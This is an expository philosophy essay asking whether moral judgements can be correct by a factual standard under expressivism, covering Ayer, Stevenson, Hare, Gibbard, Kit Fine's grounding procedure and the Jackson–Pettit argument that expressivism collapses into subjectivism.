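# Whether moral judgements can meet a factual standard of correctness under expressivism

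## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what people are doing when they make moral judgements, rather than which judgements they ought to make. Expressivism, one of its main positions, holds that moral sentences get their meaning from the attitudes they express, not from moral facts they describe. If that is right, a moral judgement has no moral fact to match. Yet expressivists still argue about morals, change their minds and tell other people that they are mistaken. This raises the question of whether moral judgements can still be correct or incorrect, and whether their correctness could be a plain matter of fact.

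One proposal, the faithfulness standard, is that a moral judgement is correct when it accurately reflects the judge's own commitments. This standard quickly runs into problems, although it looks modest and easy to check. Explaining those problems requires some terminology.

### Four readings of one sentence

Suppose Ana says over lunch, "Eating meat is wrong." Her brother Ben, halfway through a steak, says it isn't.

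A moral realist thinks Ana is describing something. On this view, acts have or lack the property of wrongness regardless of what anyone thinks about them. Her sentence is true if eating meat has that property, and either she or Ben is mistaken.

An error theorist agrees that Ana is trying to describe eating meat, but thinks the attempt must fail because nothing has the property she ascribes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares this view with atheism. A believer who says "God loves you" means to state a truth, but the atheist thinks nothing makes it true. John Mackie defended error theory about morality in 1977.

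For a subjectivist, a moral sentence reports the speaker's attitudes and is true when the speaker has them. On this view, Ana has said that she disapproves of eating meat, and Ben has said that he doesn't. Both statements are probably true, and oddly, Ana and Ben don't disagree.

An expressivist thinks that when Ana says eating meat is wrong, she expresses disapproval without stating that she disapproves. A. J. Ayer gave a blunt version of this view in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He held that saying "Stealing money is wrong" is like saying "Stealing money!" in a tone of horror. The tone shows a feeling but adds nothing that could be true or false.

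### Expressing an attitude and reporting it

The subjectivist and expressivist readings are easy to confuse because both involve Ana's disapproval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* distinguishes them with an example. A person can express dislike of a show by saying "I dislike this" or by booing. Saying "I dislike this" makes a statement, which is false if the speaker secretly enjoyed the show. A boo can be insincere, but it can't be false because it isn't a statement. People often state a feeling and express it at the same time, which makes the two hard to tell apart. Ayer pointed out that saying "I am bored" is one way to express boredom, but a tone of voice can also express it while the speaker is talking about something else.

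To see the difference, suppose Ben replies, "You don't disapprove of it. I saw you at the barbecue." He has contradicted Ana if she was reporting her attitude, but if she was expressing it, he has changed the subject from meat to her attitude.

Expressivists have two main objections to the reporting view. Ayer's is that a man can admit to sometimes approving of what is wrong without contradicting himself, which would be impossible if "wrong" just meant "disapproved of by me". The second comes from C. L. Stevenson's *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937). If "good" means "desired by me", two people who argue over whether something is good are each describing their own desires, and only a confusion about pronouns makes them think they disagree. Stevenson instead compares them to a couple choosing between the cinema and the symphony. The couple may agree on every fact about both programmes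 and still disagree, because they want different things and neither is content to leave the other's preference unchanged. Stevenson called this disagreement in interest, as opposed to disagreement in belief. Ana and Ben's dispute is at least partly of this kind.

One advantage of subjectivism is that it supplies a factual test of moral judgements. Ana's judgement is true if she has the attitude, and Ayer granted that observation could in principle settle whether she does. Stevenson thought the test discredited the theory, because it would let people prove their ethical judgements conclusively by showing that they had made no introspective error about their own desires, which nobody ordinarily accepts as proof. Ayer's alternative offered no test at all. He concluded that moral judgements "have no objective validity whatsoever" and that there is no sense in asking whether Ana or Ben is right.

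### From feelings to plans

Later expressivists found this too hasty, and they changed the view considerably. Ayer had come to it from outside ethics, as a logical positivist who held that a sentence states something only if it is true by definition or testable by observation. Moral sentences seemed to meet neither condition. Stevenson started from what people use moral language for. Someone who tells a man not to steal wants to change his attitude, and will feel the attempt has failed if the man merely notes that others disapprove. Stevenson said the difference between the older theories and his own was like the difference between describing a desert and irrigating it.

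Ayer had explained moral judgements in terms of feelings, but R. M. Hare (1952), in *The Language of Morals*, explained them in terms of principles. He took them to be general prescriptions, closer to commands than to outbursts, so that whoever calls an act wrong is committed to condemning any other act that resembles it in the relevant respects. This made room for reasoning about morals. Peter Geach still objected that "lying is wrong" seems to mean the same inside "if lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong", where the speaker need not disapprove of anything. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism*, expressivists moved from saying what moral sentences fail to do towards a positive theory of how attitudes give them meaning, partly because of this objection.

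Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard are the best-known developers of expressivist theories. Blackburn's programme, quasi-realism, tries to explain talk of moral truth, fact and error from an expressivist starting point. Gibbard (2009), in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, describes two successive versions of his view. In his 1990 book, the attitude behind a normative judgement was the acceptance of a system of norms, and in his 2003 book it was something like having a plan.

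The plan version gives Ana's sentence more content than a shudder. Gibbard (2007) proposes in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other* that to think an act morally wrong is roughly to think that it warrants guilt in the person who does it and resentment in others. Ana in effect plans to feel guilt if she eats the steak and resentment if Ben does. Gibbard concedes that talk of planning one's feelings is artificial, because nobody chooses them. In his example, someone feels a flash of resentment at a person who took the last piece of cake, then realises that the person had every right to it and that the resentment is unwarranted. The resentment may then fade, or it may not. A person's feelings can therefore conflict with their judgement, and it is the judgement that resembles a plan.

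This is why "commitment" is a better word than "feeling" for what a moral judgement might be checked against. A commitment is a lasting practical attitude, such as a plan, a norm one accepts or a disposition to approve and blame. Ana's brief appetite when she smells bacon is not a commitment to eating it.

Gibbard is as firm as Ayer that science will not settle moral questions. A full biological account of a man who decides he ought to help a stranger would include the fact that he reached that conclusion, but no fact that the conclusion was right. It would also include what else he plans, what he resents and how he behaves when helping requires sacrifice. A factual standard of correctness could draw on those facts.

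A standard of correctness is a rule that sorts judgements into those that succeed and those that fail. It is factual when the sorting depends only on facts that all sides accept as facts, such as facts of psychology or logic. The realist's test of whether eating meat really has the property of wrongness does not qualify, because the existence of such properties is what is in dispute. Being factual is not enough, however, since a rule that passed every moral judgement made before noon would be factual, yet nobody would think that passing it made a judgement correct. A serious candidate must compare a judgement with something else, and whether the two fit must matter to the person judging.

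### A model from mathematics

Formalism is the view that statements in a domain are moves within a system of rules or principles, and are correct when the system allows them. Applied to mathematics, it shows how statements could be correct without describing a realm of facts. In the simplest version, mathematics is like chess, in that the symbols stand for nothing and the mathematician moves them according to the rules.

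According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formalism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* (2011), a careful formalist would first specify the basic symbols, then which strings of them are well formed, then which arrangements of strings count as proofs. Being provable is enough to make a string a correct utterance of the system, and no further issue of truth need arise. For example, "3 + 1 = 0" is correct in arithmetic modulo 4, where counting returns to zero after three, but incorrect in school arithmetic.

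Applied to morals, the idea would make the judgement "Eating meat is wrong" correct for Ana if her principles license that judgement. Ayer allowed something close to this when he described casuistry, which works out what a moral code implies for particular cases, as an exercise in formal logic.

Gottlob Frege, a major critic of formalism, asked why mathematics would be so useful in dealing with the physical world if it were a mere game. He also distinguished the game from the theory of the game. "This formula is provable" is a substantial mathematical claim about the game, not a move in it. This is a problem for a formalist who hoped to do without mathematical objects altogether. It is less of a problem for a moral expressivist, who may even welcome the distinction, because "Ana's principles license this verdict" is then an ordinary claim, true or false, and the standard needs such claims.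 The expressivist has more trouble with the objection that Sider lists first in *Game and Term Formalism*, which is that if mathematics is just a game, its rules are arbitrary. Chess players can accept arbitrary rules, but Ana does not regard her objection to slaughterhouses as an arbitrary choice.

### Why faithfulness needs a gap

The faithfulness standard resembles the test that Stevenson ridiculed, but it is not a claim about meaning. Subjectivists claim that Ana's sentence means that she disapproves, whereas the faithfulness standard is a way of grading the sentence as an expression of disapproval. Ayer's argument about the man who approves of what is wrong therefore doesn't apply to it, and neither does the complaint about pronouns. Stevenson's remark that introspective accuracy is a strange thing to call proof still has force, though.

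The more immediate difficulty comes from expressivism itself. If Ana's moral judgement simply is an attitude of disapproval, it is hard to see how it could fail to reflect that attitude, since a thing cannot be an inaccurate copy of itself. Someone can fake a cry of pain, but the pain itself cannot be inaccurate. A test that no judgement can fail does not separate correct judgements from incorrect ones, so it is not a standard of correctness.

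To have a standard there must be two things that can come apart. Ana's case contains at least four places where they might.

What Ana says can differ from the attitude she holds. She might condemn meat to please her vegetarian in-laws, or out of habit after she has stopped disapproving of it. Her words would then misrepresent her attitude, but that is a fault in the utterance. It doesn't show how a judgement she makes silently could be mistaken.

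A person's verdict on a particular case can conflict with her general principles. Hare held that a reasoned decision rests on a principle together with a factual statement about what one would be doing. Ana's principle might be that nobody should cause suffering merely for pleasure, and her factual premise that eating meat does so. If Ben accepts both but sees nothing wrong with eating his steak, his verdict conflicts with his principle, but it may be the principle that should change. Hare's own example is a learner driver who has been taught always to signal before stopping, but who keeps both hands on the wheel when a child runs into the road. The driver has made no mistake, and the principle now has an exception. Ben may claim that eating meat is also an exception to his principle, so the conflict shows that something has to change but not what.

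**Her present commitments and improved ones.** Stevenson noticed that people who disagree in interest would often stop if they knew more about the thing in dispute. Ana might visit a farm and stop disapproving, or disapprove more strongly. A standard could compare her judgement with the one she would make if better informed. But Stevenson also saw that a sympathetic man and a cold one might learn every consequence of a public dole and still differ about whether it was good. Counting sympathy as an improvement would bring them together, but someone would then have to say why it is one, and that looks like a moral judgement.

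On Friday Ana orders the lamb, against the moral judgement she avows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, Hare held that sincere assent to "I ought" involves an overriding desire, which becomes an intention when the act looks practicable. His first reply to cases like Ana's was that such people either cannot help themselves or are using "ought" in a weakened sense. Taken strictly, this reply threatens to make it impossible by definition to act freely against a judgement one has fully made. Gibbard more cautiously leaves open whether planning to feel averse to an act must always go with planning, all things considered, not to do it.

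### Sincere, consistent, true

"Is Ana correct?" can now mean several things, and much of the faithfulness standard's plausibility comes from confusing them. Someone asking it may want to know whether Ana is sincere (whether she holds the attitude she voices) or whether her judgement is consistent with her other commitments. Both sound like factual questions, although philosophers dispute whether attitudes can be inconsistent in the logician's sense. The question can also be about whether what she says is true, and this is usually what Ben wants to know.

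Stevenson's example of a munitions maker who declares that war is a good thing helps to distinguish sincerity and consistency from correctness. Suppose the man means it, and that it fits everything else he accepts about commerce, glory and the weak. He is sincere and consistent, but most people would still say that he is wrong. An expressivist can say so too. According to minimalism about truth, to call a claim true is just to assert the claim, so denying that his judgement is true amounts to denying that war is good. But that denial is another moral judgement, made from the critic's own commitments, and even all the facts about the munitions maker's psychology do not settle it.

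## Kit Fine's factual standard for judgements that state no facts

Minimalism about truth lets an expressivist call the munitions maker's judgement false without believing in moral facts. (Whether it also helps her make sense of being mistaken herself is a harder matter.)

The same treatment works for "fact" and "property". "It is a fact that eating meat is wrong" and "Eating meat has the property of being wrong" can both be emphatic ways of saying that eating meat is wrong. Belief can be treated similarly, if believing something is no more than being ready to assert it sincerely. An expressivist who accepts all this can say that eating meat is wrong, that this is true, that it is a fact, and that Ana believes it while Ben believes something false. A realist with the same moral views would say exactly the same things. Jamie Dreier named this problem creeping minimalism in 2004. *Solving the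 problem of creeping minimalism* (Simpson 2017) defines it as the problem of telling expressivism from its rivals once expressivists accept minimalist theories of truth, representation, belief and similar concepts.

Creeping minimalism also creates a problem for the idea of a factual standard, which was supposed to rest only on facts that all sides accept. If "fact" applies to whatever a person is willing to assert, a group of vegetarians could treat the wrongness of eating meat as a fact and assess Ben's judgement by it. Ruling this out requires a stricter sense of "fact", which is surprisingly hard to define.

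### What explains a moral belief

Dreier's remedy was to ask what explains a person's having a moral belief, rather than whether there are moral facts. As Golub summarises it in *Metasemantic expressivism and the question of realism part 2*, realists explain what it is to have a normative belief by appealing to normative facts and properties, while expressivists appeal to desire-like attitudes. If Ana believes that eating meat is wrong, a realist will explain this by saying that she ascribes the property of wrongness to eating meat. Gibbard will say that she plans to feel guilt if she eats it and resentment if others do. Both may add that wrongness exists and that eating meat has it, but only the realist needs that claim to explain Ana's belief.

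This seems to locate the difference correctly, and Simpson calls the proposal almost correct, but it has trouble with error theory. An error theorist thinks Ana is trying to describe eating meat and failing, because nothing is wrong in the sense Ana intends. Since the error theorist thinks there are no moral facts, she can't appeal to them to explain what Ana believes. A test based on whether the explanation appeals to moral facts would put her with the expressivists, although she agrees with the realist about what Ana is doing. Even a realist needs some way to explain false moral beliefs, which match no moral fact.

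One could repair the test by checking whether a philosopher uses representation, rather than facts, to explain the judgement. The realist and the error theorist both explain Ana's judgement by saying that it represents eating meat as wrong, and the expressivist doesn't. But some philosophers are minimalists about all representation. They don't use it to explain any judgements, so the repaired test would count them as expressivists even about tables.

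Crispin Wright tried a different approach, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of realism. He asked what the supposed facts explain besides people's beliefs about them. The fact that a pond has frozen over explains why someone believes it has, but also why the goldfish cluster near the bottom, why a walker slips and why a thermometer on the ice reads zero. Wright argued that a moral fact explains such things only through somebody's appreciation of it. Gideon Rosen doubted that this has much to do with reality. He imagined a perfectly objective physical property whose only direct effect is on the brain state of believing that things have that property. Discovering this would not make the property any less objective. Wright can answer that this would be an empirical discovery, whereas we can know without an experiment that wrongness has no direct effect on thermometers.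 But Rosen's general suspicion remains that, when every attempt to state the issue fails, "there is ultimately nothing in the neighborhood to discuss".

### Fine's refusal to define "factual"

The English philosopher Kit Fine (2001), in *The Question of Realism*, drew a different lesson from the failures. He criticised earlier accounts of what makes a proposition factual and concluded that the notion rests on a basic metaphysical concept of reality, which nobody can define in fundamentally different terms. He then looked for a way to apply the concept without defining it. In his outline of the paper, reproduced in Corazzon's *Kit Fine. Annotated Bibliography (Third Part)*, Fine admits that these two aims are in tension, because it is hard to see how to test for something one cannot define.

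Fine is concerned with someone who accepts ordinary moral claims but denies that they describe reality. In Selim Berker's examples, from the seminar handout *Fine on Grounding (Pt. 1)* (2013), this person agrees that there are prime numbers between 2 and 6 but denies that there are numbers, and agrees that killing babies for fun is wrong but denies that there are moral truths. This sounds contradictory, but Fine reads the denials as claims about reality in the metaphysical sense, which don't conflict with ordinary arithmetic or morals. Antifactualism is the view that one may accept the propositions of a domain in this way without their stating how reality is.

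The distinction leaves room for expressivism in a way that "true" and "fact" no longer do. In a later essay, which Corazzon also quotes, Fine lists four attitudes to talk of merely possible objects. One can think such talk unintelligible, intelligible but not aimed at stating facts, factual but reducible to talk of something else, or factual and irreducible. The expressivist holds that moral talk is intelligible and nonfactual, the subjectivist that it is factual and reduces to talk of attitudes, and many moral realists that it is factual and irreducible.

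All this depends on the undefined concept making sense. Fine calls his opponents quietists and counts Simon Blackburn among them, so one of the two best-known expressivists may reject the whole approach. According to Berker, Fine has three replies to quietists who find the concept meaningless. The first is that philosophers who dismiss a whole family of concepts usually rely on the distinctions they are dismissing. The second is that a notion that appears to make sense probably does. The third is that certain debates, such as the one over whether the passage of time is real, can't be stated without the concept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kit Fine* describes this trust in notions that strike us as intelligible as a constant feature of Fine's work. That trust won't persuade a quietist who is willing to give up the debate about time as well. Berker thinks most of Fine's objections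 to particular definitions are correct, but points out how much they differ, which leaves it unclear why no definition could succeed.

A more moderate quietist grants that "factual" means something but doubts that anyone can find out what is factual. Fine took this doubt very seriously, and his procedure is meant to answer it.

### Ground

Fine uses the notion of ground, on which a truth is grounded in other truths when it consists in nothing over and above them. Two of his examples appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The truth that the couple Jack and Jill is married consists in nothing more than Jack's being married to Jill. The truth that Britain and Germany were at war in 1940 consists in nothing more than the warring activities of various individuals, such as fighting, bombing and giving orders. Truths about those activities account for the truth that there was a war.

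Fine takes ground to be the tightest explanatory connection between truths, so neither causes nor moral reasons count as grounds. A man may have done wrong because he broke a promise, but Fine holds that this "because" leaves open whether his wrongdoing consists in something more than breaking it. Ana thinks eating meat is wrong because animals suffer for it. If that "because" stated a ground, the wrongness would consist in nothing more than a fact about animals, and giving a reason for a moral view would be enough to refute expressivism.

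Judgements of ground need evidence, and Fine allows two kinds: intuitions about what consists in what, and explanatory virtues such as simplicity, breadth, coherence and the absence of circularity. He does not expect either to settle a question quickly. His example is whether moral beliefs necessarily have motivational force. Until philosophers have answered that, they can't say whether an account of moral practice is better for giving moral beliefs such force. Hare and Gibbard already disagree about a closely related question. Fine concludes that a verdict for or against realism can come only at the end of inquiry into a subject.

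### From wrongness to Sam's belief

Berker sets out Fine's procedure in four stages. It begins with a proposition that both sides accept. For example, a factualist and an antifactualist might both think that abortion is wrong. The factualist thinks they are agreeing on a fact, and the antifactualist thinks they aren't. Fine wants to turn this into a disagreement about what grounds what.

The philosophers first trace their proposition back to its grounds. Suppose they agree that abortion's being wrong consists in two further truths, that killing a human being is wrong and that abortion kills a human being. Fine assumes that a nonfactual proposition never has wholly factual grounds, so the antifactualist must take at least one of the two to be nonfactual. He also assumes that a factual proposition is never even partly grounded in a nonfactual one, so the factualist must take both to be factual.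 They therefore disagree about whether a given one of the two is factual, presumably the principle about killing, and perhaps about both. They continue until they reach a disputed proposition that nothing grounds, which Fine calls basic. If they can't agree on what the grounds are, they already have a dispute about ground. For brevity, suppose that "Abortion is wrong" is itself basic.

The factualist and the antifactualist next divide the proposition into its constituents, abortion and wrongness. Fine assumes that a nonfactual proposition must have a nonfactual constituent, and neither philosopher doubts that abortion exists. So the antifactualist must question whether wrongness is factual, and the factualist must defend it as factual.

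At the third stage, they look for a different proposition, a true one that contains wrongness and that both of them count as factual. One example is that Sam, who is not a philosopher, believes that abortion is wrong. This is a fact about Sam, whatever one thinks about wrongness. "Sam said that abortion is wrong" would also do, as would a statement about what the word "wrong" refers to. The disputed constituent must make a difference to whether the new proposition is true. In this example it does, since Sam believes that abortion is wrong but may well not believe that it is illegal.

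Fine distinguishes two kinds of factual proposition. A factual proposition is perfectly factual if all its constituents are factual too, as with "Sam lives in Leeds", and imperfectly factual if it has a nonfactual constituent. For the antifactualist, "Sam believes that abortion is wrong" is imperfectly factual, because it states a fact about Sam but has wrongness as a constituent.

At the last stage the philosophers ask what Sam's belief consists in. Fine assumes that every imperfectly factual truth has a perfectly factual ground, so the antifactualist has to describe Sam's belief without mentioning wrongness. The antifactualist could follow Gibbard and describe Sam's plans to feel guilt and resentment. The factualist has to reject this description, because on the factualist's view wrongness occurs in a basic truth and so belongs to the fundamental make-up of reality. Fine assumes that if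 a factual truth essentially involves such a constituent, every ground of that truth includes the constituent too. The two philosophers therefore disagree about whether Sam's belief consists only in his attitudes and dispositions.

Fine's conclusion is close to Dreier's, since both take the dispute to be about what accounts for moral judgement, not whether moral judgements are true. But Fine avoids the trouble with error theory, because his procedure begins from a moral proposition that both parties accept, and the error theorist accepts none of the relevant sort. He also asks for a special kind of explanation. He thinks that if "explain" has its everyday scientific sense, it is unclear why a factualist and an antifactualist should explain anything differently. They might give the same history of how Sam came to his moral views and still disagree about what holding them consists in.

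Berker has a reservation about the whole strategy. Even if the two sides always end up disagreeing about ground, that doesn't show that ground was all they originally disagreed about.

### When belief itself states no fact

The third stage needs a proposition about Sam that both philosophers count as factual, and an ambitious antifactualist may deny that there is one. Some philosophers think that saying what a word means is partly saying how people ought to use it, an idea that Gibbard takes up in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*. Similarly, saying that Sam has a belief may partly be saying what he ought to infer from it. If claims about what one ought to do state no facts, then claims about what Sam means and believes may not state any either. Berker raises this as a worry about Fine's assumption that every nonfactual constituent appears in some factual truth. An antifactualist might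 hold that all propositions about meaning, reference, belief and justification are nonfactual, and then there would be no neutral truths about Sam to argue over.

In Berker's account, Fine has two replies. One is that an antifactualism covering everything has to be established piece by piece, so nobody is entitled to assume that belief is nonfactual when arguing about morals. This is a reasonable rule of debate, but it only postpones the difficulty, since someone might first establish that belief is nonfactual.

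Fine's other reply goes further. He says that the antifactualist must concede that beliefs can be correct or incorrect by some factual standard, and that whether a person responds to the facts can itself be a factual question. If so, the two philosophers have neutral ground again. Instead of asking what Sam's believing that abortion is wrong consists in, they can ask what his believing it correctly consists in.

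This reply suggests that a judgement which states no fact can still be correct or incorrect as a matter of fact. In Berker's summary the reply doesn't specify a standard, so an expressivist still has to find one. The faithfulness standard is an obvious candidate. A formalist about mathematics might instead count the belief that there is a prime between 2 and 6 as correct because the rules of arithmetic license it. Each would have to show that the verdict is factual in Fine's sense, which means describing what it consists in without mentioning anything nonfactual. An expressivist could not say, for example, that a moral judgement is correct when a decent person would make it, unless she could also say what decency is in non-moral terms. The formalist has a comparable problem with provability because, as Frege saw, it is itself a mathematical matter.

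The faithfulness standard, which compares what Sam judges with what he is committed to, has a further weakness. The antifactualist whom Fine is answering denies that there are facts about what people judge. She will presumably also deny that there are facts about what they are committed to, since a plan has a content just as a belief does. If there are no facts about either, there is no fact about whether they match, so the standard is no use against someone who rejects all facts about content. It can still serve an expressivist who is an antifactualist about morals but accepts psychological facts, which is the more common position.

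### Why concede it?

In his summary of the reply, Berker inserts the question "why?" after "must concede". The question is fair, particularly for a minimalist. She can already say what it is for Sam's belief to be correct: he believes that abortion is wrong, and abortion is wrong. This account uses "correct" just as minimalists use "true", and its second part, that abortion is wrong, is a moral judgement. The account lets her say everything people ordinarily say about correct and incorrect moral beliefs, so she does not need a factual standard to keep talking about correctness.

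Fine's general approach suggests a better reason for the concession. According to the abstract of *The Question of Realism*, questions of factuality depend on what grounds our engagement with the putative facts. This engagement includes not only having beliefs but also checking them, giving some up and ignoring others' advice. An antifactualist has to account for all of this, and it would be strange if there were no factual difference between a person who reads a thermometer before saying how cold it is and one who guesses. It is a fact that the first person's belief would have been different if the temperature had been different, and this is one clear sense in which someone can be responsive to the facts.

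The thermometer example makes a good case for a factual standard for some beliefs. But the thermometer reader is responding to something that both sides count as a fact. When Sam considers whether abortion is wrong, an antifactualist thinks there is no moral fact for him to respond to. She can grant that beliefs about temperature have a factual standard and deny that moral beliefs have one. The example therefore doesn't establish the standard for moral beliefs that Fine needs, since his procedure requires a factual truth that contains wrongness.

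Perhaps it partly supports Fine's claim. Sam's moral belief depends on non-moral ones, for instance about what happens in an abortion and at what stage of pregnancy. It is a factual question whether he would change his mind if he found those beliefs to be false, and whether his verdict fits with the other things he approves of and condemns. An expressivist has good reason to care about the answers, because someone who held a commitment regardless of all information and all their other commitments would hardly be committed to anything. This gives her a motive for accepting a factual standard for moral judgements, but it doesn't show that she must accept one, and Berker reports Fine as saying "must".

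### A belief held for bad reasons

Berker's other doubt is that, as stated, the assumption that commits the factualist to finding wrongness in the ground of Sam's belief seems to be false. Suppose that wrongness is as fundamental as any realist could wish, but that Sam believes abortion is wrong for a bad reason, such as having read it in a fortune cookie. The wrongness of abortion seems to have nothing to do with his belief. A factualist could then agree that Sam's belief consists only in facts about his psychology, and still insist that abortion's being wrong is a fact. Fine's procedure would then produce no disagreement about ground.

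A factualist might reply that the cookie explains only how Sam came by his belief, not what makes it a belief about wrongness. A man who believes, also on the authority of a cookie, that there is gold under his lawn has a belief about gold rather than some other yellow metal, even if no gold is there. This plausibly has something to do with actual gold, because he learned the word through a chain of speakers going back to people who had handled gold. If "wrong" works like "gold", wrongness is part of the ground of even a moral belief as poorly supported as Sam's. But the analogy is doubtful, because gold affects how a ring reacts to a jeweller's acid, while moral facts, as Wright observed, don't seem to affect anything except through people's opinions of them. So the reply doesn't remove Berker's doubt, though it does show that the example can't refute Fine without an account of how moral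 words get their meaning.

Fine's talk of correctness and responsiveness offers another way to deal with the example. Whatever Sam's belief consists in, he didn't form it by responding to anything relevant. If the philosophers discuss whether he is responsive to the facts in believing as he does, appealing to the fortune cookie no longer helps the factualist agree with her opponent. She will say that being responsive here includes being sensitive to the wrongness of abortion, while the antifactualist will say that it means being sensitive to what abortion involves, in light of what one already cares about.

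But now it is unclear that they are discussing the same thing. The factualist may agree that Sam fails the antifactualist's test, and about what failing it consists in, but think there is another, more important test. Fine's procedure needs one proposition about Sam whose ground they dispute, but they have two senses of "responsive", each with an undisputed ground. The procedure would work again if they could settle on a single standard without either side building its own view of wrongness into it. Berker's two doubts are therefore connected. An explanation of why the antifactualist must concede a standard would also have to say which standard, since the fortune cookie example shows that the choice matters.

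### What such a standard would measure

Suppose an expressivist makes the concession anyway and adopts a standard based on what she accepts. It will measure how Sam's judgement that abortion is wrong relates to his other commitments, to his information and to how he would respond if either changed. Someone could investigate all this without having any view on abortion. In the fortune cookie case, Sam would do badly by this standard.

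Both philosophers in the example still think that abortion is wrong, so on a minimalist understanding of truth they must both call Sam's belief true, even though it is incorrect by the factual standard. Conversely, the munitions maker's view of war might meet the factual standard, and most people would still call it false.

More generally, Fine's own assumptions imply that no factual standard of this kind could be a standard of moral truth. If the truth of "Abortion is wrong" consisted in somebody's judgement meeting a factual standard, the proposition would have an entirely factual ground. But Fine assumes that a nonfactual proposition never has an entirely factual ground, so "Abortion is wrong" would state a fact about whoever made the judgement. This would reduce morals to psychology, and an expressivist who accepted it would face the charge of subjectivism. She can keep a factual standard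 of correctness for Sam's judgement only if she doesn't also use it to decide whether abortion is wrong.

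## Counting a moral judgement correct when it is sincere

A factual standard cannot settle whether eating meat is wrong, but Ben might still use one to learn something about Ana when she says that it is. The easiest thing to learn is whether she means it. Suppose she says it at dinner with her vegetarian in-laws. Either she disapproves of eating meat or she is just being polite, and a relative with no view about meat could discover which by learning what she plans, what she feels guilty about and whom she resents. So the rule that a moral utterance is correct when it is sincere is a factual standard. It should satisfy Fine too, since a description of Ana's disapproval need not mention wrongness.

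Philosophers disagree slightly about what sincerity requires. According to Suikkanen's *The Subjectivist Consequences of Expressivism*, Gibbard counts a speaker as sincere if she has the state of mind her words express, while Michael Ridge counts her as sincere if she believes she has it. A speaker can meet one condition without the other only if she misjudges her own attitudes, so suppose for now that Ana knows hers.

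A bigger worry is that the standard turns expressivism into subjectivism. A subjectivist thinks Ana's sentence is true when she disapproves of eating meat, and the new standard makes it correct under the same condition. If "correct" here amounts to "true", the expressivist has accepted the theory that expressivism was meant to replace.

### From convention to report

Jackson and Pettit (1998), in *A problem for expressivism*, argue that the expressivist can't avoid this. They begin with John Locke's claim that nobody can make a word stand for something he doesn't know. If a friend proposed that the two of you call some shape "Fred" but kept the shape hidden, you couldn't agree, because you wouldn't know when to say "Fred". The word "wrong" also depends on agreement, since English speakers use it by convention and could have chosen another sound, whereas a gasp can express admiration without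 any such agreement.

According to the expressivist, the convention Ana learned connects "wrong" with disapproval. To follow it, she must be able to recognise disapproval in herself, and she must say "Eating meat is wrong" only when she believes she disapproves of eating meat. That belief is an ordinary one, true if she disapproves and false if she doesn't. Jackson and Pettit conclude that her sentence has the same truth value as the belief. In a broad sense, the sentence then reports her disapproval, which makes expressivism a variety of subjectivism.

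It is hard to deny that people know roughly what they approve of and consult that knowledge when they use moral words. But the argument then moves from when Ana may sincerely say the sentence to what would make it true, and that step is doubtful. Expressivists have often pointed out that "boo" and "hurrah" are conventional signs of attitudes and yet are neither true nor false. Jackson and Pettit accept this but think it is only because the conventions for "boo" are so loose. They compare it with "but". "She is poor but honest" suggests a contrast between poverty and honesty, yet on the usual view it is true as long as she is poor and honest, because the convention about contrast isn't clear-cut enough to affect its truth. Expressivists can hardly say that moral words are this loosely connected to attitudes, since they have written at length about which attitudes those words express.

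Commands are a better model for the expressivist, since the convention for "Shut the door" is clear. Jackson and Pettit reply that "Shut the door" is true if the speaker is actually commanding someone to shut the door. They admit that this is bad English. It is also surprising that they have to say it, which suggests that their principle may be at fault.

Ridge (1999) used a question to show that a convention can attach a belief to a sentence without giving the sentence that belief's truth conditions. By firm convention, someone who asks "Have you stopped smoking?" expresses the belief that the other person has smoked, but the question isn't true or false, whatever the other person's history. Ridge concluded that an expressivist can allow Ana's sentence to express a belief about her own attitudes, because that belief isn't a moral one. Ana could admit that she disapproves of eating meat and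 still wonder whether eating meat is really wrong.

In *Reply to Ridge*, Jackson and Pettit (1999) insisted that a sentence which expresses a belief thereby reports what the belief is about, whether or not one calls the belief moral. They also asked what a moral belief could be, if not the kind of belief that a moral sentence reports. Ridge needs to answer that question. But their first point repeats the principle that his smoking example was supposed to refute, and they don't discuss the example.

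In a later paper, which Suikkanen summarises, Ridge identified the missing premise more exactly. The argument must assume that if a speaker has to believe something to be sincere, her utterance is true if and only if that belief is true. This is false of the most ordinary statements. To say sincerely that grass is green, a person may have to believe that she believes it, but the colour of the grass still determines whether her statement is true.

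### When to use a word and what to use it for

Smith and Stoljar (2003), in *Is There a Lockean Argument Against Expressivism?*, argued that the mistake lies in the idea of an agreement. English speakers agreed to use "square" to report that something is square. On the expressivist's account, they agreed to use "good" when they approve of something, but it doesn't follow that they use "good" to report their approval, or anything else that could make a sentence true.

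Jackson and Pettit answer, in *Locke, expressivism, conditionals*, that an agreement about when to use a sign can settle what the sign is for. In their example, a witness at a police line-up agrees to nod when she is in front of the man she believes attacked her. Nobody who knows this needs to ask what the nod is for. Their revised principle is that people use a sentence for a certain fact if they have agreed to use it when they believe that fact obtains and conditions are right for communicating it.

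The police want to know who attacked the witness, and she tells them by nodding. It is less clear that Ana means to tell Ben that she disapproves. On Stevenson's view, she is trying to change Ben's attitude, not to inform him of hers. But Jackson and Pettit can point to other expressivists, such as Blackburn, whom they quote as writing that people who make moral statements express a practical state, make it public or communicate it. Blackburn adds that they do this to coordinate with others, so even for him, informing people about the speaker isn't the whole purpose.

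The two sides also argued about conditionals. On a view that goes back to Ernest Adams, people learn to say "If it rains, the match will be cancelled" when they think cancellation is highly probable given rain. Many who accept this view doubt that such sentences are true or false at all. Smith and Stoljar therefore thought that people know when to use conditionals even though conditionals may not state any fact. Jackson and Pettit replied that their principle doesn't apply to conditionals. Confidence in one thing given another isn't belief in a single proposition, so there is no proposition to provide the truth conditions. They say the expressivist has nothing comparable and must appeal to speakers' beliefs about their own attitudes.

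This seems to concede too much. If a speaker can follow the rule for "if" simply by being confident of cancellation given rain, without any belief about how confident she is, then Ana should be able to follow the rule for "wrong" simply by disapproving, without any belief about her disapproval, and the argument fails at the outset. If Locke's point does show that Ana needs a belief about her own attitude, then the match-goer should need one about her own confidence, and "If it rains, the match will be cancelled" would report her state of mind, which is a result Jackson and Pettit don't want.

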